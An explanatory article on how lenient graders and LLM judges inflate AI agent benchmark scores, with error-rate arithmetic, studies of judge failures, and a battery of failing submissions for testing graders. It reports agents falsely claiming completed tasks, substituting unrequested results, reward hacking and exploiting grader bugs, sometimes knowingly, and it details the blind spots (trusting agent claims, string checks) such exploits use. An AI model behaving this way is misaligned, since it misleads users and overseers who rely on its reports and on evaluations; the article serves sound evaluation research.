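# How lenient graders make AI benchmarks gameable, and how to test a grader

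## What a grader decides and what makes it too lenient

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring an AI system's attempts at them. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers and policymakers use the scores to track how fast AI is improving. Older benchmarks mostly asked questions with short known answers, so scoring them required little more than an answer key. Many newer ones test agents, which are systems built around a language model that act over many steps by clicking through websites, calling software tools or editing code. An agent's work can rarely be checked against a single answer, so a grader has to decide whether each attempt passes or fails. The grader may be a few lines of code, another language model or a person. The published score is the share of attempts that pass. If the grader passes work that should fail, the score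 rises, and readers can't detect the error from the score alone.

Suppose an agent is asked to book Northwind flight 212 (the airline is invented) from Seattle to Boston on June 3 for no more than $300. It searches the airline's site, chooses a fare, enters the passenger's details and ends with a message to the user. Its trajectory is the record of the whole attempt, which consists of its actions, what it saw after each one, and the closing message. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of whether the agent says the flight is booked. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws this distinction with a nearly identical example.

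Suppose two agents fail at this task. One fills in the form, never presses the submit button, and reports that the booking is complete. The other finds that flight 212 costs $340, books a $280 flight on a different airline, and reports a booking under the limit. The second agent's booking is a substituted completion, which means the agent did something other than what the user asked for and presented it as the requested task.

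Both attempts are realistic. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the errors of real web agents by hand in *An Illusion of Progress?* and list failing to click "Submit" among the omissions. False reports of success are also common, though the rate depends heavily on the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 trajectories from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench and found that agents claimed completion in 3% of failures on telecom tasks and in 45 to 48% of failures in domains where only the agent could operate the system.

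### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a string match, which looks for expected text in the agent's answer. If the expected text is "booked", both failed attempts pass. A state check compares the environment after the attempt with a stored description of success. If the description only requires that the passenger hold a reservation, the check fails the unsubmitted form but passes the booking on the other airline. If the description covers flight number, date and price, the check fails both. For coding tasks, the usual grader is a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source software projects, passes an agent's patch if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks no others.

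A judge is a language model that receives the task, some part of the trajectory, and a prompt with instructions for reaching a verdict. A judge that sees only the closing message cannot tell the unsubmitted form from a real booking, although the screenshots would show that no confirmation page appeared. People can also grade, and their verdicts usually serve as the standard for the other graders.

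Anthropic rates code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid solution doesn't match the expected pattern. Model judges handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human verdicts, which are slow and expensive to collect. Brittleness makes a grader too strict. On a τ²-bench flight-booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected solution, and the evaluation marked the attempt as a failure.

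All of this depends on what counts as done. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as done if a reasonable user would consider it done. The paper assumes that such a user would accept a price of $5.95 rounded to $6, or a table booked through another reservation site, but not an unrequested warranty in the shopping cart. By that standard, the $280 ticket fails because the user named the flight. The same ticket would pass if the user had asked for any cheap flight to Boston. Some of what looks like grader error is disagreement over cases like these, and a benchmark's makers have to settle them before anyone can count errors.

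### The errors a grader can make

To count a grader's errors, a tester needs a reference label for each attempt, which is the verdict the tester accepts as correct. These labels usually come from trained human annotators. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at booking tasks, and 300 of those attempts truly succeed.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 270 | 140 | 410 |
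| Grader fails | 30 | 560 | 590 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the grader passes, here 270 of 300, or 0.90. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes, here 140 of 700, or 0.20. A lenient grader is one with a high FPR. The Youden index, J = TPR − FPR, measures how well the grader separates success from failure. It is 0.70 here, and it would be zero for a grader that passed everything or flipped a coin. Precision, calculated from the top row of the table, is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, here 270 of 410, or 66%.

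The grader is right on 830 of the 1,000 attempts. "83% agreement with human labels" sounds respectable, and it is compatible with a third of all passes being wrong. (Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, is a common companion figure for this reason.)

Lowering the FPR tends to lower the TPR too. On 140 trajectories with human labels, Rosset and colleagues measured an FPR of 0.45 and a TPR of 0.76 for the judge that comes with WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark of web tasks. Their own stricter grader, the Universal Verifier, had an FPR of 0.01 and a TPR of 0.68, so it almost never passed a failure but rejected about a third of the successes.

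### From error rates to the reported score

Call the true success rate p and the rate that the grader reports q. An attempt that passes is either a success that the grader recognized, which happens with probability TPR × p, or a failure that it let through, which happens with probability FPR × (1 − p). Adding the two and collecting the terms in p gives

q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for language-model judges. The relation comes from work on screening tests, which estimates how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Anyone who knows both error rates can use it to estimate p.

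With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, an agent with a true success rate of 0.30 scores 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.41. The benchmark overstates the agent's success rate by 11 percentage points, even though the grader is right 83% of the time. The error is larger on harder tasks because there are more failures to pass by mistake. If the agent succeeds on only 5% of tasks, it scores 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.235, nearly five times its true rate, and fewer than one in five of its passes are real. An agent that never succeeded would score 0.20.

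The formula also multiplies real gains by J, so an agent that improves by ten points appears to improve by seven. A lenient grader inflates the scores of weak agents most. It can understate the scores of very strong agents, because they give it few failures to pass by mistake and many successes to reject. For this grader, the switch from overstating to understating comes at p = 0.67. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with TPR 0.90 and FPR 0.30, it comes at p = 0.75.

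So far the error rates have stayed fixed. Suppose instead that p stays at 0.30 and only the failures change. The agent leaves fewer half-empty forms behind and writes tidier closing messages, so the grader passes half of the agent's failures instead of a fifth. The reported rate becomes 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.62, a rise of 21 points, even though the agent books no more flights than before.

A grader's error is differential when its rate depends on which agent did the work, and the evidence that this happens is strong. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judge models grade patches from 35 coding agents on the same 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. One judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed 7.5% of one agent's failed patches and 95% of another's, with the other agents in between. With the task held constant, the FPR was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than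 for the weaker half. Li stresses that this is a correlation among public submissions, and the reference labels come from test suites, which can also be wrong. Still, a change in FPR from 0.20 to 0.50 is well within the range Li observed.

The formula also reproduces real scores. Rosset and colleagues took 593 WebVoyager attempts by an agent running on GPT-5, of which the benchmark's own judge had passed 90.6%, and regraded them with the Universal Verifier, which passed 71.0%. Against the Universal Verifier's verdicts, the original judge had a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.72, so the formula gives 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.71, or about 0.905. The original judge probably overstated the agent's success rate by less than twenty points, since the Universal Verifier rejects many real successes. For a smaller agent, Fara-7B, the original judge's FPR was 0.60, so here too the stronger agent's failures were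 more convincing.

### Outcome validity and task validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions that a benchmark result has to meet. One is outcome validity, which means that the grader gives a positive verdict if and only if the task was done. In the table, this is a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so q equals p. SWE-bench Verified falls short because a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. The paper cites an earlier analysis in which agents passed without a correct patch on 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks.

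Task validity depends on the task, not the grader's verdict. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. WebVoyager is supposed to measure how well agents navigate websites. Xue and colleagues built an agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It succeeded on 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. People graded those attempts, and a perfect grader would have reported the same 51%, so the successes were genuine but poor evidence of navigation skill.

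WebVoyager also has problems with outcome validity. Xue and colleagues trace many of its judge's false positives to final messages in which the agent claimed things that had not happened. That explanation may not apply in other settings. When Li randomly added the agent's final message to the material shown to judges of code patches, the share of failed patches they accepted did not measurably rise.

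The same flaw can count as a failure of either kind of validity. In the airline section of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the grader counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity, because doing nothing takes no knowledge of ticketing rules. Elsewhere in the same paper, they also list it as a violation of their checks on outcomes, because the expected end state is too easy to reach. Both descriptions fit, but the first implies improving the tasks and the second implies improving the grader.

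### Misgrading, exploitation and a developer's gain

A false positive raises a score by the same amount whatever caused it, but the cause matters when deciding what to do about it. NIST, the US standards agency, says a scoring function should capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming by the models under test. A grader can fail to capture that intent even when no model is gaming it.

This is honest misgrading. The agent tried to book flight 212 but overlooked the submit button, and the grader missed the mistake too. Nobody has adapted to the grader, so the inflation comes only from its error rates. Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value once people make it a target. The law applies as soon as someone picks the top scorer. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) calls the mildest form regressional, meaning that selecting for an imperfect proxy necessarily also selects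 for its noise. The top agent on a leaderboard therefore probably owes a larger than average share of its score to errors in its favor.

An agent exploits a grader when its behavior has shifted toward whatever the grader passes. This is reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, defines as improving a measured objective through its omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. Reinforcement learning can cause this without the agent planning it, because it makes rewarded behavior more frequent. For example, if the reward comes from a judge that sees only closing messages, attempts that end with a confident "your flight is booked" earn reward whether or not a reservation exists, so training makes confident endings more common.

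The agent doesn't need to know that a judge exists for that process to occur. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a case from OpenAI that hardly anyone would call cheating. A reward model, the automatic grader used in training, happened to score texts higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, and developers then used those models' outputs to train further models, which spread the habit.

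Some agents appear to recognize that their exploits are invalid. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the nonprofit evaluator's scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted shortcuts in synthetic machine-learning tasks and classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. The agents often submitted exploits that they had recognized as invalid. Because these tasks contained planted shortcuts, the rate is weak evidence of how often agents find shortcuts elsewhere. Whether an agent knows that an exploit is invalid affects how far to trust the agent, but the formula for q does not include it.

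A developer can gain from a lenient grader even if its agent has learned nothing about the grader. Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* gives the example of Sakana AI, which claimed superhuman performance at writing kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. But 31% of the company's kernels that the KernelBench benchmark had graded as correct were wrong. Zhu and colleagues explain that the benchmark's tests varied the numbers in each kernel's input but never the shape or memory layout of the data, so a kernel that worked for only one layout could pass. This doesn't show that the company knew about the problem.

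Ordinary product decisions can produce such a gain. Suppose a team compares two versions of its booking agent. The first succeeds 30% of the time, and the grader passes a fifth of its failures, so it scores 0.44. The second never succeeds, but the grader passes half of its failures, so it scores 0.50. If the team ships the version with the higher score, it will ship the one that never books the flight, and it may do so in good faith. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* reserves the label "adversarial" for cases where an agent with different goals from the regulator's causes the measure to fail. That label would fit a developer who picks a grader because it is lenient, but not this team, which only trusted its benchmark.

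## Finding what the grader does not check

Reading a grader can expose many of its weaknesses before anyone runs an agent. A reviewer lists everything that must be true for a task to count as done, then looks up what material the grader receives and what its prompt or code checks in that material. An agent can miss a requirement and still pass if the material doesn't show whether the agent met it, or if the prompt or code doesn't check for it.

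The booking on flight 212 has four requirements. Three simple graders would cover them like this:

| Requirement | Judge that reads only the closing message | Judge that sees only the last screenshot | Check that the passenger has a reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reservation exists | Agent's claim only | Visible if the attempt ended on the confirmation page | Checked |
| It is for flight 212 on June 3 | Agent's claim only | Visible if the page lists the flight | Not checked |
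| It cost no more than $300 | Agent's claim only | Visible if the page lists the price | Not checked |
| The agent bought and changed nothing else | Agent's claim only | Not visible | Not checked |

Even detailed state checks can miss changes that the task didn't call for. Zhu and colleagues found that the checks in WebArena and OSWorld, two benchmarks of web and desktop tasks, cover only the parts of the environment that the task was supposed to change. An agent that booked flight 212 and also cancelled the passenger's return flight would pass such a check.

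### Judges that take the agent's word

A single line in a judge's prompt can determine how much weight the judge gives an agent's claims. *WebVoyager* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, prints its judge's prompt in full. The judge receives the task, the agent's final response and screenshots from the attempt, but no list of the agent's actions. The prompt instructs the judge to trust the screenshot if the response contradicts it, but to "choose to believe the content" if the response contains something that the screenshots don't show.

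The second rule probably exists because an agent can read an answer on one page and finish on another, so the last screenshots don't show the answer. But the rule also applies when the agent made the answer up. The agent that filled in the form for flight 212 never pressed the submit button, but its last screenshot shows a completed form, which doesn't directly contradict the message "your flight is booked". A judge that follows the rule can therefore pass the attempt. Another line of the same prompt forbids assumptions about anything the screenshots don't show. The two instructions conflict, and the verdict may depend on which one the model gives more weight.

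Xue and colleagues give two examples of the invented answers behind many of this judge's false positives, both from Browser Use, an open-source web agent. When asked for Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, the agent listed Hondas in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Murrieta, California. In the other task, it was asked for the most recent health and safety jobs and presented a listing as the most recent without sorting the results by date.

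Because of such cases, Xue and colleagues did not show the final response to their own judge, WebJudge. When both judges ran on GPT-4o, WebJudge agreed with human verdicts 83.6% of the time and the WebVoyager judge 73.9%. The judges also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the final response alone. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) still reprints the old prompt, including the line about believing the content.

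### Too few screenshots, or too many

A judge that receives screenshots may still get too few or too many. Xue and colleagues tested two common designs on attempts by Operator, OpenAI's web agent, which often produced more than 100 screenshots per task. A judge called Autonomous Evaluation received only the final screenshot and the list of actions, so it missed what was on earlier pages. The WebVoyager judge received all the screenshots, which overloaded the model. For both judges, agreement with human graders fell sharply as the attempts grew longer.

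Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more directly in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They collected 931 trajectories from four agents using Android apps, and graduate students labeled each one as a success or failure. The researchers then tested six judging methods with five language models. The simplest judge was 2.4 to 7.0 points more accurate, depending on the model, when given 48 screenshots spread over the attempt instead of only the last one. But accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points when the researchers used 192 screenshots and shrank them to keep the total number of pixels the same.

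A missing screenshot can make a judge too strict or too lenient. In one of the phone tasks, an agent had to create a subfolder in the phone's photo folder. It did so and then moved to another screen, so judges that relied on the final screenshot failed it. A judge can be too lenient when the missing screenshot would have shown a mistake. For example, an agent that picked the wrong date early on might finish on a page that lists flight numbers and prices but no date. For each requirement, it helps to ask when in the attempt the evidence would appear and whether the judge gets a screenshot from that point.

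### Incomplete work that passes

Judges' most common error is to accept a task that the agent didn't finish. The best evidence comes from *OSReward*, in which Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate computers and phones. They built their own web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android environments, wrote the tasks themselves, and ran agents based on four families of models. Three annotators read every screenshot, thought and action in each trajectory, then independently labeled it a success or a failure. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers settled the case together. The final set had 1,019 trajectories, with 440 successes and 579 failures. Each judge read the last five screenshots and the text of every step.

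About two-thirds of the judges' errors were acceptances of incomplete tasks, and this was the most common error for every judge. A language model sorted the errors into types, and people rechecked its work. Wrong acceptances of any kind outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, or about two to one among the strongest judges. This is partly because the set contained more failed trajectories than successful ones. With that accounted for, the judges were still a little over twice as likely to misjudge a failure as a success.

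Individual models differed widely from these averages. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, had a TPR of 0.91 and an FPR of 0.11. GPT-4o had a TPR of 0.97 and an FPR of 0.31, and Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, passed more than half of all failed attempts. All of them did worse on a subset of 284 difficult trajectories, most of which the annotators had disagreed about. On this subset, Claude Opus 4.8's FPR rose to 0.30 and GPT-4o's to 0.83. Because 70% of these trajectories were failures, a judge that rejected everything would have been 70% accurate, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8.

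Sun and colleagues trace this leniency to the text that agents write as they work. When they removed the agent's thoughts and actions from what the judges were given, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Choosing different screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5 to 7% of verdicts, no more than changed when the same judge was run twice with some randomness. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, so a confident account of a failed attempt misleads the judges.

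That explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The comparison is uneven because the researchers removed all of the text but always left the judges at least one screenshot. Accuracy also fell without the text, so the text must have contained a good deal of true information. Most of that information seems to be in the record of actions, since removing only the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. A grader's designer might therefore keep the actions and trust the agent's comments on them less.

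Wang and colleagues examined what judges miss by running five judging methods from existing benchmarks, each with GPT-5-mini and with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and collecting the trajectories that at least four of the five methods got wrong. The false positives fell into three classes. The last two columns of the table give the number of cases for each model.

| Class | Example task | Why the attempt failed | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL |
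|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed constraint | Find the nearest parking lot | The agent opened a parking lot from the map results without establishing that it was the nearest | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | Create a note with a given name and text | The agent typed the text but never saved the note | 5 | 27 |
| Surface match | Find the cheapest flight from Hong Kong to London on August 31 | The agent reached the right results page but never identified the cheapest flight | 8 | 17 |

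The classes overlap, since the flight search also misses the constraint "cheapest". Even so, when two people independently classified 30 of the judges' errors, they agreed on all but one. The same prompt can produce a strict judge with one model and a lenient one with another, and you can't tell which by reading the prompt. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 shared errors were rejections of successful attempts, while with Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were acceptances of failures.

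Reading a grader's prompt does show whether it covers constraints at all. WebJudge first extracts a list of explicit requirements from the task. If the task contains a word such as "cheapest", "closest" or "most recent", the prompt requires the agent to have used the website's sort or filter function. Ranges must match exactly, so an agent that filters for items under $25 fails a task that specifies items under $50. The prompt also instructs the judge to fail attempts that never reach a necessary "Save" or "Submit".

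Rules like these have their own gaps, because they check a step that usually leads to the right result, not the result itself. An agent that reads all six offers on a page and picks the cheapest has done the task without sorting anything. The WebJudge prompt for Online-Mind2Web, the researchers' own benchmark, makes an exception for pages that already show every item, but their general-purpose prompt does not.

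Sun and colleagues suggest that an explicit instruction to verify completion might reduce the leniency they found, though they didn't test one. The WebVoyager judge is lenient even though its prompt already includes a version of this instruction, which is to fail the attempt if a task has two parts and the agent omits one.

### Judges that have the evidence and pass the work anyway

Some false positives occur even when the judge has all the information it needs. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8. The judge only had to add these to get 53 and see that the answer was wrong, but it accepted the answer. Zhu and colleagues report the case as an example of an unreliable judge.

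*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested on a larger scale whether judges use the evidence they are given. The study concerns false successes, which are failed attempts that the agent reports as complete. It used 295 customer-service trajectories from τ²-bench, divided about equally between false successes, true successes and honest failures, in which the agent admits that it couldn't do the task. Five models judged the trajectories under five prompts. One prompt left out the agent's closing message, another removed everything the agent had written, and a third included a checklist of points to verify.

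Each judge answered whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence in that answer. The study combined the two into a failure score, so "completed" with a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and "not completed" with a confidence of 0.6 stays 0.6. The study reports the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

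Suppose a judge gives two false successes scores of 0.1 and 0.6, and two true successes scores of 0.1 and 0.2. The false success with 0.6 scores higher than both true successes. The one with 0.1 ties with one true success, which counts as half, and scores lower than the other. The AUROC is therefore 2.5 out of 4 pairs, or 0.625. Unlike the FPR, the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold between pass and fail, so changing the threshold can't fix a judge whose AUROC is close to 0.5.

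The best score from any combination of judge and prompt was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't see the closing message. It scored 0.576 with the closing message, so confident endings seem to explain part of the problem but not most of it. Missing information doesn't explain the rest, because Sonnet scored 0.632 when it had the benchmark's own task specification, which the agents had never seen.

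The trajectories did contain usable evidence. Simple classifiers trained on their words and word pairs separated false from true successes with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data. However, these detectors learn the vocabulary of a particular business. When trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, they scored between 0.66 and 0.70, only slightly above the best judge.

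The study also reports a much wider gap on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate shopping, music, payment and other personal apps. A detector scored 0.953 there, and the best judge scored 0.537. These figures measure something different, because this part of the test contained no true successes. The detector learned to separate false successes from honest failures, while the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was always "no". A perfect judge that was equally sure of every verdict would have scored 0.5. The scores are therefore not evidence that judges can't recognize failure or that the detector can recognize success.

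On AppWorld, the judges tended to rate false successes as more complete than honest failures, which pushed several scores far below 0.5, with Sonnet's as low as 0.274. AppWorld agents write no closing message, and the judges saw only the list of calls that each agent made to the apps. The author attributes the bias to judges taking a long and complicated series of calls as a sign of completion, even if none of the calls changed anything. The call counts only partly support this explanation. On the hardest tasks, false successes averaged 51 calls and honest failures 34, but on the easiest tasks, false successes averaged 23 and honest failures 37.

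A grader's designer can separate the calls that read information from the calls that change something. Only a call that creates a reservation could book flight 212, no matter how many times an agent searches for it. In one AppWorld condition, the judges' prompt included a reminder that reading alone can't complete a task that requires a change. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.394 to 0.537, close to what a judge that treated both kinds of failure alike would get.

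The limit of 0.65 applies to the five models in the study, which also included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. It may not hold for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which did much better in tests by Sun and colleagues. However, those tests included cases other than false successes.

### Gaps in tests and state checks

A grader written in code doesn't rely on an agent's claims unless someone programmed it to, but it checks only the cases its programmer thought of. The simplest gaps are in string matches. A search for "booked" also matches "the flight could not be booked". Zhu and colleagues include such negations in their checklist for benchmark makers, along with agents that list every possible answer to be sure of including the correct one.

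For tests that run an agent's code, the reader should list which inputs vary and which stay the same. Zhu and colleagues estimate that KernelBench, which never varies the shape or memory layout of its inputs, overstates the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. It graded one faulty kernel as correct even though the kernel split its work among parallel threads without checking that each thread had data to process. With more threads than data, the kernel would read memory that it had never filled.

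In some KernelBench tasks, the random inputs also barely affect the output. One task computes relu(x − 2), which equals x − 2 when that is positive and zero otherwise. If every x lies between 0 and 1, the answer is always zero, and a kernel that returned zeros without computing anything would match it. Another task takes the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is 1/n whatever the input. More random tests of the same kind would not expose a wrong kernel in either case.

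CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications, but for one attack its grader checked for a command instead of the command's effect. The attack extracts information from a database by timing its replies. The attacker adds a condition to a query to test a guess about the data, along with a SLEEP command that makes the database pause if the condition is true, so a slow reply confirms the guess. The grader searched the database's log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5%.

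The same benchmark included another attack, in which the agent tricks the web application into sending a request to a forbidden server. The grader counted any contact with that server as success, but the agent could also reach it directly from its own network. When the benchmark's makers blocked that route, success rates fell by 10%. In both cases the grader checked for a trace that a successful attack leaves, but other actions could leave the same trace. A check on the flight 212 booking would have the same flaw if it only confirmed that the airline's server received a booking request, because the server also receives one when the payment is declined.

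SWE-bench's gaps come from tests that people wrote for other purposes. One of its tasks concerns seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, which failed to handle missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values. The test blanks out both values in several rows, so x and y are always missing together. An agent called IBM SWE-1.0 passed the test with a patch that removes the missing values from each column separately and reports an error if the columns end up with different lengths. But if one x value is missing and no y values are, the user gets an error instead of a curve. If x is missing in one row and y in another, the lengths match but some x values are paired with y values from other rows, which is arguably worse because the user gets no warning.

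Tests that miss such cases affect rankings more than scores. According to an earlier analysis cited by Zhu and colleagues, wrong patches that pass inflate agents' scores by only about 2% on average. But many agents have nearly the same score, so correcting the scores changed 24% of the positions on one SWE-bench leaderboard and 41% on another. Even if SWE-bench's tests checked the reported bug perfectly, they would not check whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which a maintainer also considers when deciding whether to merge a patch.

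### Correct results reached the wrong way

A state check can be right about the final state and still pass an attempt that a company would find unacceptable. Suppose an agent books flight 212 on June 3 for $280 but tells the passenger that the ticket is refundable, which it isn't. The database still matches the description of success in every detail. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a corrupt success, in which the agent reaches the correct final state but breaks a rule or misinforms the user along the way.

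They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then served as a judge that read the company's policy, the expected outcome and the full transcript. It checked six things:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether its statements about the policy were accurate
- whether it had done what it claimed to have done
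- whether it reported data correctly
- whether it respected the user's wishes
- whether it answered the user's questions

An attempt still counted as a success only if it passed all six checks. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58. Kimi's fell from 0.61 to 0.27 and Mistral's from 0.68 to 0.16, putting Kimi ahead of Mistral. Across the three models and both domains, between 27% and 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported were corrupt.

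The researchers read all 131 airline-task attempts that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 94 to 95% of them. Some of the remaining cases were quibbles, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. But reading only flagged cases can't reveal violations the judge missed. This matters for the comparison between models because GPT-5, which came out best, graded its own attempts as well as its competitors'.

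The size of the drop also reflects a severe rule, under which a single inaccurate remark about the policy cancels a success just as an unauthorized refund does. Cao and colleagues name this as a limitation. A benchmark that weighted violations by the harm they cause would probably report a smaller drop. Whether the original 0.79 was wrong depends on what the benchmark was meant to measure. It is accurate as a rate of correct final states, but much too high as an estimate of how often a company could have let GPT-5 handle a customer unsupervised.

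### Deciding which substitutes count

Agents often do something slightly different from what the user asked, and a grader can't determine whether to accept it, however much evidence it has, unless someone has settled what the task requires. Suppose the user wants a table for two at a particular restaurant on Friday at 7 p.m. and mentions a reservation site. That site has nothing left, so the agent books the same table on a second site. The user still gets the dinner, so the substitute is acceptable, and Rosset and colleagues would accept it too. It would not be acceptable if the second site charged a deposit that the user hadn't approved, or if the user had chosen the first site to spend a voucher there. A table at a different restaurant would fail in every version, because the user wanted that particular restaurant.

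The benchmark's purpose can matter more than the user's point of view. If the task exists to test whether an agent can operate the first site, a booking on the second site proves little, even if the user is happy with it. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' annotators failed any answer that the agent hadn't obtained or verified through the computer it was operating, even if the answer was correct. A user who only wanted the fact wouldn't care whether the agent remembered it or looked it up, but a developer who wants to know whether the agent can find facts it doesn't remember has reason to care.

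It also matters whether the agent says what it has done. Flight 212 turned out to cost $340, so nobody could book it for $300. Most users would prefer an agent that reports the price and asks how to proceed over one that books an unrequested ticket on another airline. But the benchmark has to list that response as a correct outcome. If it accepts only a reservation on flight 212 for $300 or less, the honest agent fails, and other agents can pass only if the grader makes a mistake.

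Benchmarks that leave such questions open produce both false passes and false failures. One of the phone tasks in the study by Wang and colleagues reads "Start chatting in message." The benchmark counts it as done once the agent opens a new conversation, but judges expected a sent message and failed a successful attempt. BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one, so a grader that compares the output with a single reference rejects one of the queries. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions omit legitimate ways of helping the customer. In some of these, a check written in ordinary language accepted the alternative while the database comparison rejected it.

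Benchmark makers should settle these cases before anyone grades an attempt, because afterwards whoever decides will usually know which agent benefits from a generous reading. For the restaurant booking, the rule might be that any reservation site is acceptable, that the restaurant, date and party size are fixed, that the time may shift by 15 minutes, and that the agent may not commit the user to a payment. The same wording should go to the annotators and into the judge's prompt, as it did when Sun and colleagues ruled out answers from memory. Otherwise a judge and an annotator can follow their instructions correctly and still reach opposite verdicts.

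## Testing the grader with work that should fail

The easiest way to test a grader is to give it work that is known to be wrong and count how often the grader passes it. Reading the grader's prompt or code suggests where it might be lenient, and this test shows whether it is. The test needs no annotators because the tester writes the submissions and knows they should fail.

1. Pick a sample of tasks, including some where the right response is to report that the task can't be done.
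2. For each task, write several failing submissions in the form that the grader normally receives, such as a message, a set of screenshots or a database.
3. Add a correct submission for each task as a control.
4. Run the grader with the same model, prompt and pass mark that produce the published scores.
5. Count the passes separately for each kind of submission, and read every one that should have failed.

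A judge may need several runs on each submission. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI gave the company's production judge three identical copies of one piece of work. It scored them 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

### A graded battery

The failing submissions should range from absurd to nearly correct, because a grader that rejects an empty reply may still accept the wrong flight. For the booking on flight 212, a battery of seven could look like this:

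| Submission | Example | What a pass reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No actions and an empty message | The starting state already counts as success, or the grader treats a missing answer as correct |
| Fixed reply | "The task is complete," whatever the task | The grader doesn't compare the reply with the task |
| Every possible answer | The agent books every flight to Boston that day | The grader looks for the right item and ignores the rest |
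| Confident claim | "I booked flight 212 for $280," with no booking | The grader takes the agent's word |
| Partial job | The form is complete but the agent never submits it | The grader misses the last step or rewards progress |
| Substituted item | A $280 ticket on another airline | The grader checks for a booking but not for the user's conditions |
| Planted defect | Flight 212 as requested, with the passenger's surname misspelled | The grader doesn't check that detail, or gives it too little weight |

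The next table shows how many passes each of three graders might give on 50 booking tasks, all of which can be completed. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Submission | Judge that reads only the closing message | Check that the passenger has a reservation | Check of flight, date and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed reply | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Every possible answer | 6 | 50 | 50 |
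| Confident claim | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial job | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Substituted item | 41 | 50 | 0 |
| Planted defect | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct booking (control) | 49 | 50 | 50 |

The judge passes 48 invented bookings and 49 real ones, so its verdict is almost no help in telling whether a booking exists. The check of flight, date and price is much better, but it doesn't cover extra bookings or the name on the ticket. Its designer may not have noticed these gaps.

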